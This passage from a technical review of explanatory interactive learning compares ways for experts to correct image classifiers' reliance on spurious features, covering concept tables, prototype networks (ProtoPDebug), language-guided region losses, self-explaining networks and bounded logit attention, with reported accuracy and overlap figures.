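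Stammer and colleagues simulated the expert in these experiments by supplying the true rule for each class, which amounts to giving the system the answer. They also tried a single, more realistic objection, that grey should never matter. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes have equal numbers of test scenes, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen by about 13 points on average. Forbidding the use of grey for every class seems to have harmed the classes that had no problem with it.

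The system also depends on a nearly correct table. The first part of the system learned to describe objects from labelled scenes of the same kind, where every object has a definite shape and colour. For skin lesions, someone would have to decide which columns the table needs and label thousands of lesions accordingly.

### Prototypes and phrases

Other methods require less from the expert than a full list of concepts. A prototype network learns a set of small image patches from its training data and scores a new picture by how closely parts of it resemble these patches. It explains its output by pairing each of these parts with the patch it resembles. ProtoPDebug, one of the methods in the overview by Teso and colleagues, lets a person review the patches and mark those the network should forget or keep. An extra loss term then steers training away from patches similar to the rejected ones.

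An expert who finds a patch with a source tag can reject the patch once instead of marking the tag in every photograph. But a patch is still a piece of an image. If one shows the edge of a pink-tinted mole, a dermatologist can't tell whether the network matches the edge or the tint, and would probably keep the patch.

An expert could avoid that ambiguity by writing an instruction such as "ignore the tint". Petryk and colleagues (2022) let a user describe the relevant object in words, such as "a photo of a bird". A vision-language model maps where the object is, and an explanation loss trains the classifier to use that region. The expert doesn't have to draw, but the phrase is still converted into a region, so the method suits "look at the bird" much better than "ignore the tint". The map may also be inaccurate, like the rough regions that CLIP suggested in *CAMAL*.

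### Networks with a built-in explanation

A correction to a Grad-CAM heatmap can fail because the heatmap misrepresents the network. One response is to make the explanation part of the computation. A self-explaining neural network computes its score as

$$y = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the image and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight that the network gives it for this image. If a ragged border has a strength of 0.9 and a weight of 2, it adds exactly 1.8 to the score. Kadir and colleagues cite a proposal to use such networks in XIL because explanations computed afterwards can be fragile and unfaithful. An expert can then object to a term that really is in the sum. But if the network learns its own concepts, somebody has to work out what each one means, and the sum doesn't explain how the network arrived at the weights.

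Bounded logit attention keeps the explanation as a map. It adds a trainable module after the last convolutional layer that selects which part of that layer's output the classifier uses, and this selection is the explanation. In their study of gender classification, Satriani and colleagues compared it with Grad-CAM as the basis for RRR. With images on which the network was confident, bounded logit attention had an overlap with the person of 0.356, compared with 0.328 for Grad-CAM, and its accuracy was about one point higher. The overlaps are not strictly comparable because they come from different kinds of map.

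They describe the method as faithful by design, which is true for the cells of the last layer but not for pixels, and the resulting map still shows only which regions affected the output. The masks in the study outline the whole person, including clothes, although Satriani and colleagues list reliance on clothing among the stereotypes they want to reduce. A network that sorted people by their clothes would satisfy those masks even with a perfectly faithful explanation.
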